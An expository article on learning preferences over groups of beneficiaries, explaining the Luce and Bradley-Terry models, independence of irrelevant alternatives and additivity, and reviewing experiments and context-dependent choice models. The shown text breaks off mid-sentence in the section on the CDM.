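# Learning preferences over groups of beneficiaries when choices depend on context

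## Two assumptions behind fixed scores for beneficiaries

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people value from their choices. Some of these choices are about whom to help when not everyone can be helped, such as which patient gets a kidney, which household gets aid first, or which pedestrians a car should spare. The standard models give each possible recipient one fixed score and predict that people will usually choose the recipient with the higher score.

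Suppose a respondent would save a girl rather than an old woman. An interviewer then adds the same man to both sides, and the respondent switches to saving the old woman and the man. This example is hypothetical, though experiments do find changes of this general sort. The respondent may have a reason (perhaps the old woman and the man look like a couple) or may have answered carelessly. Either way, a model that adds up one fixed number per person cannot reproduce both answers, because the man adds the same amount to each side.

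A *beneficiary* is a person or other being whom an option would help or spare. A *group* is the set of beneficiaries that one option helps, and it may have a single member. A *menu* is the set of options available in one choice. The menu in the interviewer's first question has two groups of one, and the menu in the second has two groups of two.

### How answers become scores

Developers of chatbots use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose steps Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe in *RLHF and IIA*. Annotators see a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the one they like better. The developers use these picks to fit a reward model, a function that scores any response to any prompt. They then adjust the language model so that it produces responses with high scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies fitting the reward model with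 maximum-likelihood estimation of a binary logit, economists' standard model of a choice between two alternatives.

Much the same method yields allocation weights when people compare patients instead of responses. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors among themselves. The researchers described patients by age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and other illness (none, or skin cancer in remission), which makes eight profiles. They showed 289 people all 28 pairs of profiles and asked each time who should receive the one kidney available. From the 8,092 answers they estimated a score for every profile. The young, light-drinking, otherwise healthy patient has a score of 1 by convention. The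 same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, an otherwise healthy 70-year-old light drinker 0.070, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission 0.003. An algorithm then maximised the number of transplants and broke ties by choosing the solution whose patients had the highest total score. In simulations it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one.

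Other projects take a similar approach. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) uses a choice model to rank households for humanitarian aid and passes the ranking to a human reviewer, though the model has so far been trained only on synthetic data.

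Scores estimated from divided opinion turn into firm priorities once an algorithm maximises them. A follow-up to the kidney study, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), points out that such an algorithm will always save a patient of profile 1 (the top profile) over one of profile 2 (the same except for heavy drinking), yet the scores imply that about one answer in eleven would favour profile 2. So it matters a good deal whether a fixed score described the answers properly.

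### The Luce model and its two-option case

The model behind such scores takes its name from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. Give each option $i$ a fixed utility $u_i$. The *Luce model* then puts the probability of choosing $i$ from a menu $C$ at

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_{j \in C} \exp(u_j)}.$$

With two options on the menu this becomes the *Bradley-Terry model*:

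$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\exp(u_i) + \exp(u_j)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(u_i - u_j))}.$$

Choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding the same constant to every $u_i$ doesn't change them. Many papers instead use the strength $\pi_i = \exp(u_i)$, which makes the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ equal to $\pi_i / (\pi_i + \pi_j)$. The kidney scores are strengths. For example, among light drinkers, the 30-year-old with cancer in remission has a score of 0.236 and the healthy 70-year-old has a score of 0.070. The model's probability that a respondent picks the younger patient is 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.070), or about 0.77. Their utilities are −1.44 and −2.66, and the difference of 1.22 gives the same probability.

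Noothigattu and colleagues used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which is closely related to the Bradley-Terry model but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. In practice, the two usually fit data very similarly, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023).

If utilities are fixed, the odds of choosing $i$ over $k$ must equal the odds of $i$ over $j$ multiplied by the odds of $j$ over $k$, a condition known as the *product rule*. Freedman and colleagues give a made-up example in which 63 of 100 people choose patient a over b, 58 of 100 choose b over c, and 72 of 100 choose a over c. Multiplying the first two odds (1.70 and 1.38) gives 2.35, which implies 70 choices of a over c. The fitted model cannot match all three counts exactly, so it predicts 64, 59 and 71. The gap of two answers in a hundred is no cause for concern, because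 chance alone would produce it. A gap of twenty that persisted with more data would mean that no set of fixed scores fits.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The Luce model also constrains what happens when the menu grows. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) is the condition that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on the menu. For any two menus $A$ and $B$ that both contain $i$ and $j$,

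$$\frac{P(i \mid A)}{P(j \mid A)} = \frac{P(i \mid B)}{P(j \mid B)}.$$

Giving each option one fixed score in the Luce model means accepting IIA, because the sum in the denominator cancels from the ratio of two choice probabilities and leaves $\exp(u_i - u_j)$. Luce also proved the converse, which *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) restates. If no option has probability zero and IIA holds on every menu, then some set of fixed utilities reproduces all the choice probabilities.

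The condition makes it possible to predict many choices from little data. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) gives the example of a person who chooses among three items with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Under IIA, these probabilities determine how often the person would choose each item in any pair. The person would choose the first item over either of the others eight times in nine, and would choose equally often between the other two. In the more general model the paper proposes, the same three probabilities are compatible with any pairwise probabilities.

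The standard problem for IIA is near-duplicate options. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If dogs and cats are equally popular, a Luce model with only "dog" and "cat" as options gives each a probability of one half. Adding "feline" with the same utility changes all three probabilities to one third, so the probability of "dog" falls just because a synonym for "cat" was added. The sensible answer is one half for "dog" and one quarter each for "cat" and "feline".

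This can corrupt a reward. Xu and colleagues fitted a standard reward model to menus of four chatbot responses, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 responses received higher scores even where a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer the GPT-4 style and split evenly over its three responses, each is chosen about 23 per cent of the time, while the single GPT-3.5 response is chosen 30 per cent of the time. A questionnaire that listed three similar old patients beside one young patient could overrate the young one in the same way. Xu and colleagues add that the flaw is not pronounced with pairwise data, and both the kidney and the Moral Machine answers are pairwise.

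### Additivity

IIA places no condition on what an option contains. An option could help one person or fifty, and IIA would still concern only the odds between whole options. To score groups that no respondent has ever seen, modellers need a second assumption. *Additivity* is the condition that the value of a group is the sum of fixed values of its members,

$$V(G) = \sum_{b \in G} v_b,$$

where "fixed" means that $v_b$ is the same whoever else belongs to the group.

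The Moral Machine system assumes additivity. Noothigattu and colleagues described each option by the number of characters of each of 20 types (girl, female doctor, dog and so on), the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Utility is a weighted sum of these features. A second doctor therefore adds as much utility as the first, and a girl adds the same amount whether she is with an old woman or a dog.

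Health economists use a similar form, with choice models that add up the attributes of each alternative. In *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) call this practice risky for moral choices, because people often make them using rules of thumb, emotion or convictions about rights. Their argument draws on moral psychology and concerns attributes in general. It does not show that the value of a group differs from the sum of its members' values.

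Freedman and colleagues were more careful than most about group values. They did not use the scores to choose between two patients of one profile and three of another, because no respondent had compared different numbers of patients. Their tie-break still depends on additivity, since it compares total scores over sets of patients and the respondents had only compared one patient with another.

An additive model must also specify whether to add utilities or strengths. Noothigattu and colleagues object that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. The choice of scale also changes predictions. Suppose a patient with a score of 1 joins each side of the comparison between the 30-year-old with cancer and the healthy 70-year-old. A model that sums utilities still gives 0.77 for the younger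 patient's side, because the added patient cancels out. A model that sums strengths gives 1.236 / (1.236 + 1.070), or 0.54. A preference that only weakens when both sides gain the same member may thus be evidence against adding utilities but for adding strengths. A *reversal*, a change large enough to switch which option people prefer, is harder to reconcile with either model, because adding the same amount to both totals leaves the larger one larger.

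### Three ways for context to matter

Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A Luce model can treat the four groups in the opening example as separate items, with a utility of 1 for the girl, 0 for the old woman, 0 for the girl with the man, and 1 for the old woman with the man. The model then gives a probability of 0.73 to choosing the girl over the old woman, and the same probability to choosing the old woman with the man over the girl with the man. IIA holds on every menu made from these four items, but additivity fails because the girl would have to be worth both more and less than the old woman. The example contains a *within-group interaction*, meaning that part of a group's value comes from its members being together.

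IIA can fail even when each option is a single recipient. An interviewer asks one respondent many times to choose between a girl and an old woman, and the respondent picks the girl in 60 per cent of answers. When the interviewer adds a boy as a third option, the shares become 30 per cent for the girl, 30 for the boy and 40 for the old woman. The odds of girl to old woman move from 3:2 to 3:4, which reverses the preference and violates IIA. This doesn't violate additivity, since each group has only one member. A *menu effect* is a change in the odds between two options caused by the other options on the menu.

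A recipient's weight can also depend on whom the competing option would help, which is called a *cross-option interaction*. This can happen with only two options and one person in each. Suppose a respondent chooses the girl over a man in 60 per cent of answers, the man over the old woman in 60 per cent, and the girl over the old woman in 90 per cent, perhaps because age counts for more when the difference in age is large. Under the product rule, the last figure would be only 69 per cent. IIA cannot hold here either, although pairwise answers cannot test it directly because two different pairs never share both their options. If IIA held, the odds in each pair would equal the odds between the same two people on a menu with all three, and the odds on a single menu always multiply.

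Real choices break the product rule. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of decisive votes, but their results against shared opponents imply 60.3 per cent (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*). The items there are chatbots, not people in need. Closer to the subject, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a weaker condition on choices among Moral Machine characters: if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i should beat k at least as often as i beats j and as j beats k. The choices violated this condition by more than a single ranking with random noise could explain, though language models made them, not people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes outright cycles in people's choices to different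 attributes dominating different comparisons, which is a cross-option interaction.

Some cross-option interactions can't be detected from the answers. If facing the old woman raised every rival's weight by the same amount, the answers would look the same as if the old woman had a lower score. The opening example is also ambiguous. Because the man joined both sides at once, he may have changed the value of the person he joined or the value of the person opposite. An interviewer could begin to separate these effects by changing one side at a time.

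*Context effect* is the general word for all three, and researchers have built models for each.

| Context effect | What changes | What is held fixed | Which assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu effect | The other options on the menu | The two options under comparison | IIA |
| Within-group interaction | The other members of a beneficiary's own group | The beneficiary and the competing option | Additivity |
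| Cross-option interaction | Whom the competing option would help | The beneficiary's own group and the number of options | One fixed utility per option: the product rule fails across pairs, and IIA fails once all the options share a menu |

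## Experiments in which preferences among beneficiaries change

Psychologists have tried to shift people's preferences about whom to help by adding an option, by showing one option alone or beside another, and by changing the way people express a preference. Most of their experiments give each participant only one version of the question, then compare the average answers of the people who saw each version. A reversal in such a study means that the average or majority preference switched from one option to another between versions. It doesn't show how many individuals would have switched if they had seen both.

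### Adding a third option

Much of the work on added options uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can flip a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one other person. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing.

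Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011), in *Trolley problems in context*, put both interventions on the same menu. They gave each of 168 Northwestern University students one of five menus. Pushing always led to one death and doing nothing to five, while flipping the switch led to either two or four. The students rated every option on their menu from −3 (disapprove) to +3 (approve), with no zero. The mean ratings were as follows.

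| Menu | Students | Push (1 dies) | Switch (2 or 4 die) | Do nothing (5 die) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, do nothing | 43 | −0.70 | | 0.19 |
| Switch with 2 deaths, do nothing | 42 | | 1.07 | −0.40 |
| Switch with 4 deaths, do nothing | 19 | | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Push, switch with 4 deaths, do nothing | 21 | −0.24 | −0.57 | −0.86 |
| Push, switch with 2 deaths, do nothing | 43 | −1.33 | −0.95 | 0.23 |

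When pushing and doing nothing are the only options, doing nothing is ahead by 0.89 points. Adding the two-death switch widens the gap to 1.56, which is a change of strength. Adding the four-death switch turns the gap around and puts pushing 0.62 points ahead. (The paper's text places this reversal in the menu with the two-death switch, but its own means put it in the other one.)

The evidence for this reversal is weak. A test of whether the gap between pushing and doing nothing differs among the three menus gave F(2,104) = 3.06 with p = .05, so differences this large would arise about one time in twenty even if the menu had no effect. Only 21 students saw the menu on which the order flipped, and the two ratings there have standard errors of 0.41 and 0.37. If the ratings are independent, the gap of 0.62 between them is little more than one standard error of the difference, and chance could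 easily have produced it.

A second reversal in the same data has much stronger support. When pushing was not an option, students rated the two-death switch higher than doing nothing, with means of 1.07 and −0.40. When pushing was an option, the mean rating of the switch fell to −0.95 (p = .000001) and that of doing nothing rose to 0.23. The share of students who rated the switch positively fell from 79 to 23 per cent.

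Shallow and colleagues explain the pattern by a *similarity effect*, familiar from consumer research, in which a new option takes most from the option it resembles, as "feline" would take from "cat" in the pet example. On this account, the two-death switch resembles pushing and the four-death switch resembles doing nothing. A rival explanation is that direct comparison makes people attend more to the number of deaths. That would also explain why the two-death switch lost approval when presented beside an option with one death. But it implies that pushing should gain approval from any comparison with the switch, and pushing lost approval beside the two-death switch. This loss would favor the similarity effect, but the result is borderline, and the well-supported reversal fits both explanations.

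Approval ratings also differ from choice shares. A person can disapprove of every option, as the average student did on the menu with the four-death switch, and IIA does not constrain ratings. Inferring a menu effect from these ratings requires assuming that people would choose the option they rate highest.

Shallow and colleagues describe a study by Huebner and Hauser (2010) that asked participants for choices. One group could flip a switch or do nothing. Another group could do nothing or choose between two identical side tracks with one person on each, and fewer of them chose to act. A Luce model with fixed utilities predicts that more would act. If 80 per cent of people would flip a single switch, the odds of acting are 4:1, and a second switch with the same utility raises them to 8:1, or 89 per cent. A model that treats the two tracks as one option would keep the share at 80 per cent.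 Because fewer people acted, the share who did nothing rose when an option was added. This violates *regularity*, the condition that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Shallow and colleagues give only the direction of the change, so it counts as a change of strength.

The philosopher Peter Unger claimed that adding certain irrelevant options to the footbridge case would overturn the usual verdict against pushing. Wiegmann and Meyer (2015), in *When killing the heavy man seems right*, found no significant effect with Unger's own materials. With adapted materials, people were more likely to prefer pushing to doing nothing when certain other options were available. Intuitions also carried over between the cases with several options and the case with two, in both directions. A person's answer can therefore depend on the options they saw earlier as well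 as the present ones, which complicates any questionnaire with many questions.

In *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer tested the same claim on expert moral philosophers as well as lay people. The extra options raised the ratings of pushing, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the lay people. This makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a mistake that a little training would remove, though a higher rating by itself is only a change in the strength of a judgment.

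An added option can therefore make people view pushing more or less favorably, depending on the option. But pushing and flipping the switch save the same five people. The options differ in how many others die and what act kills them, so these experiments are only partly about whom to help.

### Judging one case alone or beside another

In *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) paid 153 students at the Hebrew University 20 shekels for an unrelated task, then invited them to donate real money towards a drug that cost 1.5 million shekels. The drug would save either one sick child or a group of eight, depending on the questionnaire. Students who also saw names, ages and a photograph gave an average of 10.71 shekels for the single child and 5.03 for the group.

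Kogut and Ritov had cut the single child's photograph out of the group portrait, so the group consisted of that child and seven others. If donations measured value, an additive model could explain the result only by giving the other seven children a negative combined value. Another possible explanation is that the drug cost eight times as much per child when there was only one child, so the single family might have seemed in greater need of donors. Kogut and Ritov therefore ran a version with the same cost per child, in which 67 students said how much they would be willing to give. They still offered more for the single child, 38.62 shekels compared with 27.85 for the group. Most of the evidence on additivity comes from driverless-car dilemmas, where researchers have found an interaction between children and adults.

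A second experiment, with 185 students, tested whether people still favor a single child over a group when they compare the two. The group of seven did not include the single child. Students who saw only one case gave an average of 9.50 shekels if it was the child and 5.60 if it was the group. Among students who saw both cases and could donate to only one, the preference reversed, with average donations of 2.29 to the child and 5.29 to the group. Of the 62 students in this condition, 43 chose the group and 19 chose the child, although about a third of the 62 gave no money.

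Another set of students saw both cases and could divide their money as they liked. They gave 2.45 shekels to the child and 3.05 to the group, a difference well within chance, and 20 of the 37 who gave anything gave the same amount to each. Seeing both cases together removed the preference for the child, but people preferred the group only when they had to pick one. Kogut and Ritov think that a single identified child arouses stronger emotion, which dominates when people judge one case alone, and that people give more weight to numbers when they compare cases.

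Later work casts doubt on the first half of this reversal. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a study from a companion paper that Kogut and Ritov published in the same year as the reversal. In the original study, which had 120 participants and hypothetical donations, the effect of identifying details depended on whether there was one victim or a group (p = .009). The replication recruited 2,003 Americans and kept 1,835 after exclusions. It found no such interaction (p = .67), and an identified single victim attracted no larger contributions than an unidentified one. Mean contributions in the four original conditions ranged only from 2.70 to 2.85 on the replication's scale.

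Majumder and colleagues found a preference for victims from the participants' own group. When there was a single victim, the means were 2.94 for an insider and 2.58 for an outsider. When there was a group of victims, they were 2.80 for insiders and 2.22 for outsiders. Only the difference for groups was significant when the two were tested separately. They also report a meta-analysis of 41 effects that found a correlation of .05 between identification and helping, and a reanalysis that found a correlation of .002 after adjusting for publication bias.

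Each participant in the replication judged only one case, so the replication did not test what happens when people see two cases together. It still matters for the reversal, which requires two opposed preferences. If people who judge one case alone do not favour the single child, then comparison creates a preference for the group rather than reversing an existing one.

### Seven preferences and three ways of asking

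In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, Erlandsson (2021) ran the broadest test of this kind, with ten online studies and 9,187 participants. Each participant read about hypothetical medical projects and either judged one project alone, judged two side by side, or chose which of two to carry out. Those who judged projects rated each one's attractiveness from 0 to 100 and allocated part of a budget to it. In some comparisons the two projects treated the same number of patients, while in others the project for the kind of patient people were expected to favour treated fewer.

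The unequal comparisons are more revealing because participants had to weigh a characteristic of the patients against the number of patients. The table gives rounded mean ratings and the share of participants who chose the smaller project. Erlandsson tested three of the seven preferences twice, but the table includes only the first study for identified patients and for the proportion of patients treated.

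| Smaller project v larger project | Rated alone | Rated side by side | Chose the smaller project | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 relative v 3 strangers | 70 v 63 | 71 v 76 | 70% | Yes |
| 4 Americans v 6 Poles | 68 v 72 | 71 v 75 | 47% | No; a preference for the six appears in the side-by-side ratings |
| 1 identified patient v 3 unidentified | 80 v 80 | 63 v 87 | 13% | No; a preference for the three appears |
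| 4 out of 4 in need v 6 out of 100 | 73 v 44 | 80 v 63 | 46% | No; a preference for the four disappears |
| 4 patients now v 6 in a year | 69 v 70 | 80 v 71 | 80% | No; a preference for the four appears |
| 4 children v 6 adults | 65 v 67 | 74 v 76 | 60% | Not established |
| 4 with healthy habits v 6 who smoke and drink | 65 v 65 | 63 v 69 | 59% | Not established |
| 4 women v 6 men | 67 v 71 | 66 v 73 | 31% | No; a preference for the six appears |

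Only the comparison between relatives and strangers produced statistically significant preferences in opposite directions. When each participant rated just one project, the project helping one relative was rated higher than the project helping three strangers. When participants rated both projects side by side, the strangers' project was rated higher. When they had to choose, 52 picked the relative and 22 the strangers. The side-by-side difference is only just significant (p = .046), and Erlandsson did not adjust for the many tests he ran. There is stronger evidence that ratings and choices differ. Across both studies of preferences for one's own group, participants favoured the smaller project helping their own group more often in forced choices than in ratings (p < .001).

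In the comparison of healthy patients with smokers, the ratings favoured the six smokers and the choices leaned towards the four healthy patients, but a 59 per cent share among 90 people could be due to chance. The comparison of children with adults is similar. In the remaining rows, a preference appears or disappears, which is more than a modest change in strength but isn't a reversal.

Erlandsson explains these differences by three properties of a characteristic. The first is how easy it is to judge in isolation. People can see that 4 out of 4 is a high proportion, but it is hard to tell whether six patients is a lot without another number for comparison. The second is how easily people can justify giving the characteristic weight. Saving more lives is easier to justify than saving the patient whose name is given. The third is *prominence*, the tendency of some characteristics to count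 for more in choices than in ratings. Family membership seems to be prominent.

The comparison between women and men shows that a preference can depend on how participants are asked to respond. When each project treated six patients, the side-by-side ratings were 71 for the women and 70 for the men, and 63 of 75 participants divided the budget equally. But in the forced choice, 62 of 80 picked the women. When the choice was between four women and six men, 52 of 75 picked the men, so a difference of two patients outweighed gender in most choices.

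Erlandsson points out that a forced choice is a different task from a rating and also leaves people no way to express indifference. Researchers could separate these two differences by forbidding equal ratings or by letting people decline to choose, but these studies used neither method.

### Equal when people match, unequal when they choose

In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) asked the same people both kinds of question. In the first task, *matching*, participants saw two medical projects with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the projects equally attractive. For example, a participant might state how many men a project must treat to be as attractive as one that treats 100 women. An answer of 100 implies that the participant values women and men equally.

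In Sweden, 1,007 people did the matching task, and 150 of them gave usable answers to a follow-up at least a month later. In the follow-up, they chose between pairs of projects that were equally attractive according to their earlier answers. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Americans, who did the choice task straight after the matching task. Of 605 participants, 435 remained after attention and comprehension checks.

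In the matching task, 88.3 per cent of the Swedish participants and 94.9 per cent of the American ones valued female and male patients equally. Most of those who valued them equally then chose the project for women: 114 of 135 in Sweden (84.4 per cent) and 337 of 409 in the United States (82.4 per cent). The instructions were to choose at random if the projects seemed equally attractive, and the American study supplied a random number generator.

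Nationality produced a similar pattern. About 76 per cent of the Swedish participants and 81 per cent of the American ones valued compatriots and foreigners equally when matching. Of these, 94 per cent of the Swedes and 90 per cent of the Americans chose to help their compatriots. The effect also appeared among people who valued one group above the other. In the American study, 116 people had valued children above adults when matching. They then chose between helping fewer children and more adults, with the numbers taken from their own matching answers, and 83 per cent chose the children.

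These results show that a preference can be absent in one task and widespread in another. They are not reversals in the strict sense, since indifference is not an opposite preference. Random inconsistency is a poor explanation. People do sometimes answer the same question differently on two occasions, but if they were indifferent, they would choose the project for men about as often as the project for women. The order of the projects may have added to the preference for women in Sweden, where the project for women always came first and 61 per cent of participants chose the first of two identical projects. In the United States, the researchers randomised the order. Choices between identical projects were then about even, while the preference for women remained.

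The matching answers may not show real indifference. Matching is a demanding task, and the printed number may draw people's answers towards it. Someone who would need 103 men to balance 100 women might write 100. In that case, the choice task revealed a slight preference that already existed. Erlandsson and colleagues favour another explanation, which they describe as speculative. In their account, people want to express preferences they can justify, and the easiest position to justify is that women and men count equally. A forced choice rules this answer out, so people choose the next easiest to justify, which is to help the women.

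Not every difference between the tasks was stable. One dilemma asked participants to choose between a project for patients who would certainly die without treatment and one for patients whose chance of survival would rise from 30 to 70 per cent. In Sweden 79 per cent chose the project that prevented certain deaths, compared with 46 per cent in the United States. The researchers suggest that differences in the delay between tasks, or in the participants, may explain the gap between the countries.

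### Response mode as an input to the model

A *response mode* is the way in which a person expresses a preference, such as matching, rating or choosing. Suppose that 80 per cent of people choose a project for women over an equally large project for men. A Luce model converts this split into a utility gap of

$$u_{\text{women}} - u_{\text{men}} = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

If the same people match the projects as equally attractive, their answers imply a utility gap of zero, and therefore a 50:50 split. No single pair of fixed utilities is consistent with both tasks.

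The gap of 1.39 also does not necessarily indicate a strong preference. An 80:20 split can come from people who care a great deal about the difference but sometimes choose carelessly, or from a large majority who use a slight preference to break a tie. The choices between four women and six men in Erlandsson's study help to distinguish these explanations, because two extra patients outweighed gender.

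Under an additive model, this ambiguity leads to a large error. Let each woman add $f$ and each man $m$ to the utility of a project. The 62:18 split between six women and six men gives $6f - 6m = 1.24$, and the 23:52 split between four women and six men gives $4f - 6m = -0.82$. Solving these gives $f \approx 1.03$ and $m \approx 0.82$, so a woman counts as much as 1.25 men. With 100 patients on each side, these values imply a utility gap of about 21, so practically nobody should choose the men. In the American matching study, however, 72 of the 409 people who had valued women and men equally chose the men. The comparison is only rough because the two studies used different participants and materials. Still, the results would fit together better if the advantage applied to the project as a whole rather than to each woman, or if choices became more random as the groups grew.

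Matching and choosing can involve the same two projects with the same patients. The difference between the answers is then not a menu effect, because the menu has not changed. It is not a within-group interaction or a cross-option interaction either, because every patient has the same companions and the same competitors in both tasks. A model whose only inputs are the groups and the menu must assign the same values in both, however flexible it is. It needs the response mode as a further input. One simple form is

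$$V_r(G) = a_r\, n(G) + b_r\, w(G),$$

where $r$ is the response mode, $n(G)$ is the number of patients in the group, and $w(G)$ is 1 for a group of women and 0 for a group of men. For two groups of equal size, the matching answers imply $b_r = 0$, while an 80:20 split in forced choices implies $b_r = 1.39$.

Estimating such a model requires answers in more than one response mode, preferably from the same people, with the mode and the menu varied separately. If a questionnaire used ratings whenever there was one project and forced choices whenever there were two, a model without the response mode would attribute the whole difference to the menu. Kogut and Ritov's second experiment would have had this problem if it had only compared donations to one case with choices between two. They also included a condition in which students saw both cases and could give to both, which makes it possible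 to separate the effect of seeing a second case from the effect of having to choose.

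## Models in which the menu changes an option's utility

In the trolley experiments, approval of flipping the switch depended on whether pushing was also an option. To represent a result like this as a choice, a model has to give the same option different utilities on different menus. Economists and computer scientists have built several such models, mostly to predict what people buy or book and how they travel. In the examples below, the response mode is fixed and each option helps one recipient, so only the menu can change the answer.

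### The universal logit and its expansion

The most permissive model is the *universal logit*, which Seshadri and colleagues trace to work in 1977 by the economist Daniel McFadden and others. It keeps the Luce formula but gives every option a separate utility on every menu:

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{\exp(u_i(C))}{\sum_{j \in C} \exp(u_j(C))}.$$

This model can fit any choice probabilities above zero exactly, because an analyst can set $u_i(C)$ to the logarithm of $P(i \mid C)$. Since each menu has its own utilities, the model predicts nothing about a menu that no respondent has seen. For example, choices between a girl and a man, and between a girl and an old woman, do not constrain the utilities on a menu with all three.

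The model becomes more useful when its utilities are a sum of simpler parts. Batsell and Polking, who studied market shares, proposed an expansion of this kind in 1985. Seshadri and colleagues use the version

$$u_i(C) = h_i + \sum_{j} h_i(j) + \sum_{\{j,k\}} h_i(j,k) + \dots,$$

where the sums run over the other options on the menu. Here $h_i$ is the option's own utility and $h_i(j)$ is the effect on $i$ of having $j$ on the menu. The *pair effect* $h_i(j,k)$ is whatever $j$ and $k$ do to $i$ together beyond the sum of their separate effects. The expansion continues through triples and larger sets until it has used every other option on the menu. Some of these numbers are a matter of convention, because adding a constant to every utility on a menu changes no probability. Seshadri and colleagues settle them by making the effects of each set of options sum to zero over the options outside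 it.

With all its terms, the expansion is the universal logit again. Modellers make it manageable by stopping early. If there are $n$ options and the expansion stops after $p$ kinds of term (own utilities, single-option effects, pair effects and so on), the number of free parameters is

$$\sum_{q=1}^{p} \binom{n}{q-1}(n-q).$$

| Number of recipient types | Own utilities only (Luce) | Plus single-option effects | Plus pair effects | All effects (universal logit) |
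|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8, as in the kidney study | 7 | 55 | 195 | 769 |
| 20, as in Moral Machine | 19 | 379 | 3,609 | 9,437,185 |

### Stopping after single-option effects

The *context-dependent random utility model* (CDM) of Seshadri and colleagues keeps the own utilities and the single-option effects and sets everything else to zero. An option's utility is then

$$u_i(C) = h_i + \sum_{j \in C,\, j \neq i} h_i(j).$$

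Seshadri and colleagues simplify this by defining $u_{ij} = h_i(j) - h_j$, which combines the effect of $j$ on $i$ with $j$'s own strength as a competitor. Adding up these numbers over the other options gives

$$\sum_{j \neq i} u_{ij} = h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h_i(j) - \sum_{j \in C} h_j.$$

The last sum is the same for every option on the menu, so it cancels when utilities become probabilities. The CDM is therefore

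$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{j \in C,\, j \neq i} u_{ij}\right)}{\sum_{k \in C} \exp\left(\sum_{j \in C,\, j \neq k} u_{kj}\right)}.$$

The model has one $u_{ij}$ for each ordered pair of options, or $n(n-1)$ in total. Adding the same constant to all of them does not change the choice probabilities, so $n(n-1)-1$ are free. For 20 recipient types, that is 379 parameters, compared with 19 in the Luce model. The Luce model is the special case in which $u_{ij}$ depends only on $j$, so adding option $j$ to the menu changes the utility of every other option by the same amount.

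### A reversal with three recipients

Suppose three patients need the same kidney. Patient A is young and has a fair chance of a successful transplant. Patient B is older and has a very good chance. Patient C is as old as B and has a slightly lower chance than B. Let the parameters be $u_{AB} = 0.4$, $u_{BA} = 0$, $u_{AC} = -0.5$, $u_{BC} = 0.5$ and $u_{CA} = u_{CB} = -1$. These invented numbers follow a pattern that resembles the attraction effect in consumer research, in which a slightly inferior version of an option makes the original look better.

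| Patient | Utility without C | Probability | Utility with C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.34 |
| B | 0 | 0.40 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.61 |
| C | | | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0.05 |

Adding C turns A's 0.4 lead over B into a 0.6 deficit. Hardly anyone chooses C, but the odds of choosing A over B fall from about 3:2 to about 5:9, which reverses the preference and violates IIA.

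B's share also rises from 0.40 to 0.61, which violates regularity. No mixture of people with fixed utilities could produce this rise if the menu each person sees is independent of their preferences. Adding C puts another positive term in the denominator of each person's Luce formula, which lowers their probability of choosing B and therefore lowers the average. The reversal alone would be weaker evidence, because B could overtake A just because C drew mostly from people who would otherwise choose A.

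The parameters also imply that respondents choose B over C with probability 0.82 and A over C with probability 0.62. Under the product rule, the probability of choosing A over C would be 0.87. The CDM can therefore represent a cross-option interaction between two recipients as well as a menu effect among three.

Seshadri and colleagues give a more extreme reversal, in which a's share rises from 11 to 80 per cent when c joins a and b on the menu. Such examples show what the CDM can express, but they are not evidence for it. With three options, it has as many parameters as the universal logit (five), so it can fit any choice probabilities.

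The decision to ignore pair effects starts to matter with four options. Take the problem of near-duplicates again, with one young patient and several identical old ones. If half of the respondents would always help the young patient and the rest would help an old one, the young patient's share should stay at one half however many old patients are on the menu. In the CDM, a second old patient must lower the utility of the first by $\ln 2$ to keep the young patient at one half. With three old patients on the menu, each has two near-duplicates and loses $2\ln 2$, so the young patient's share becomes

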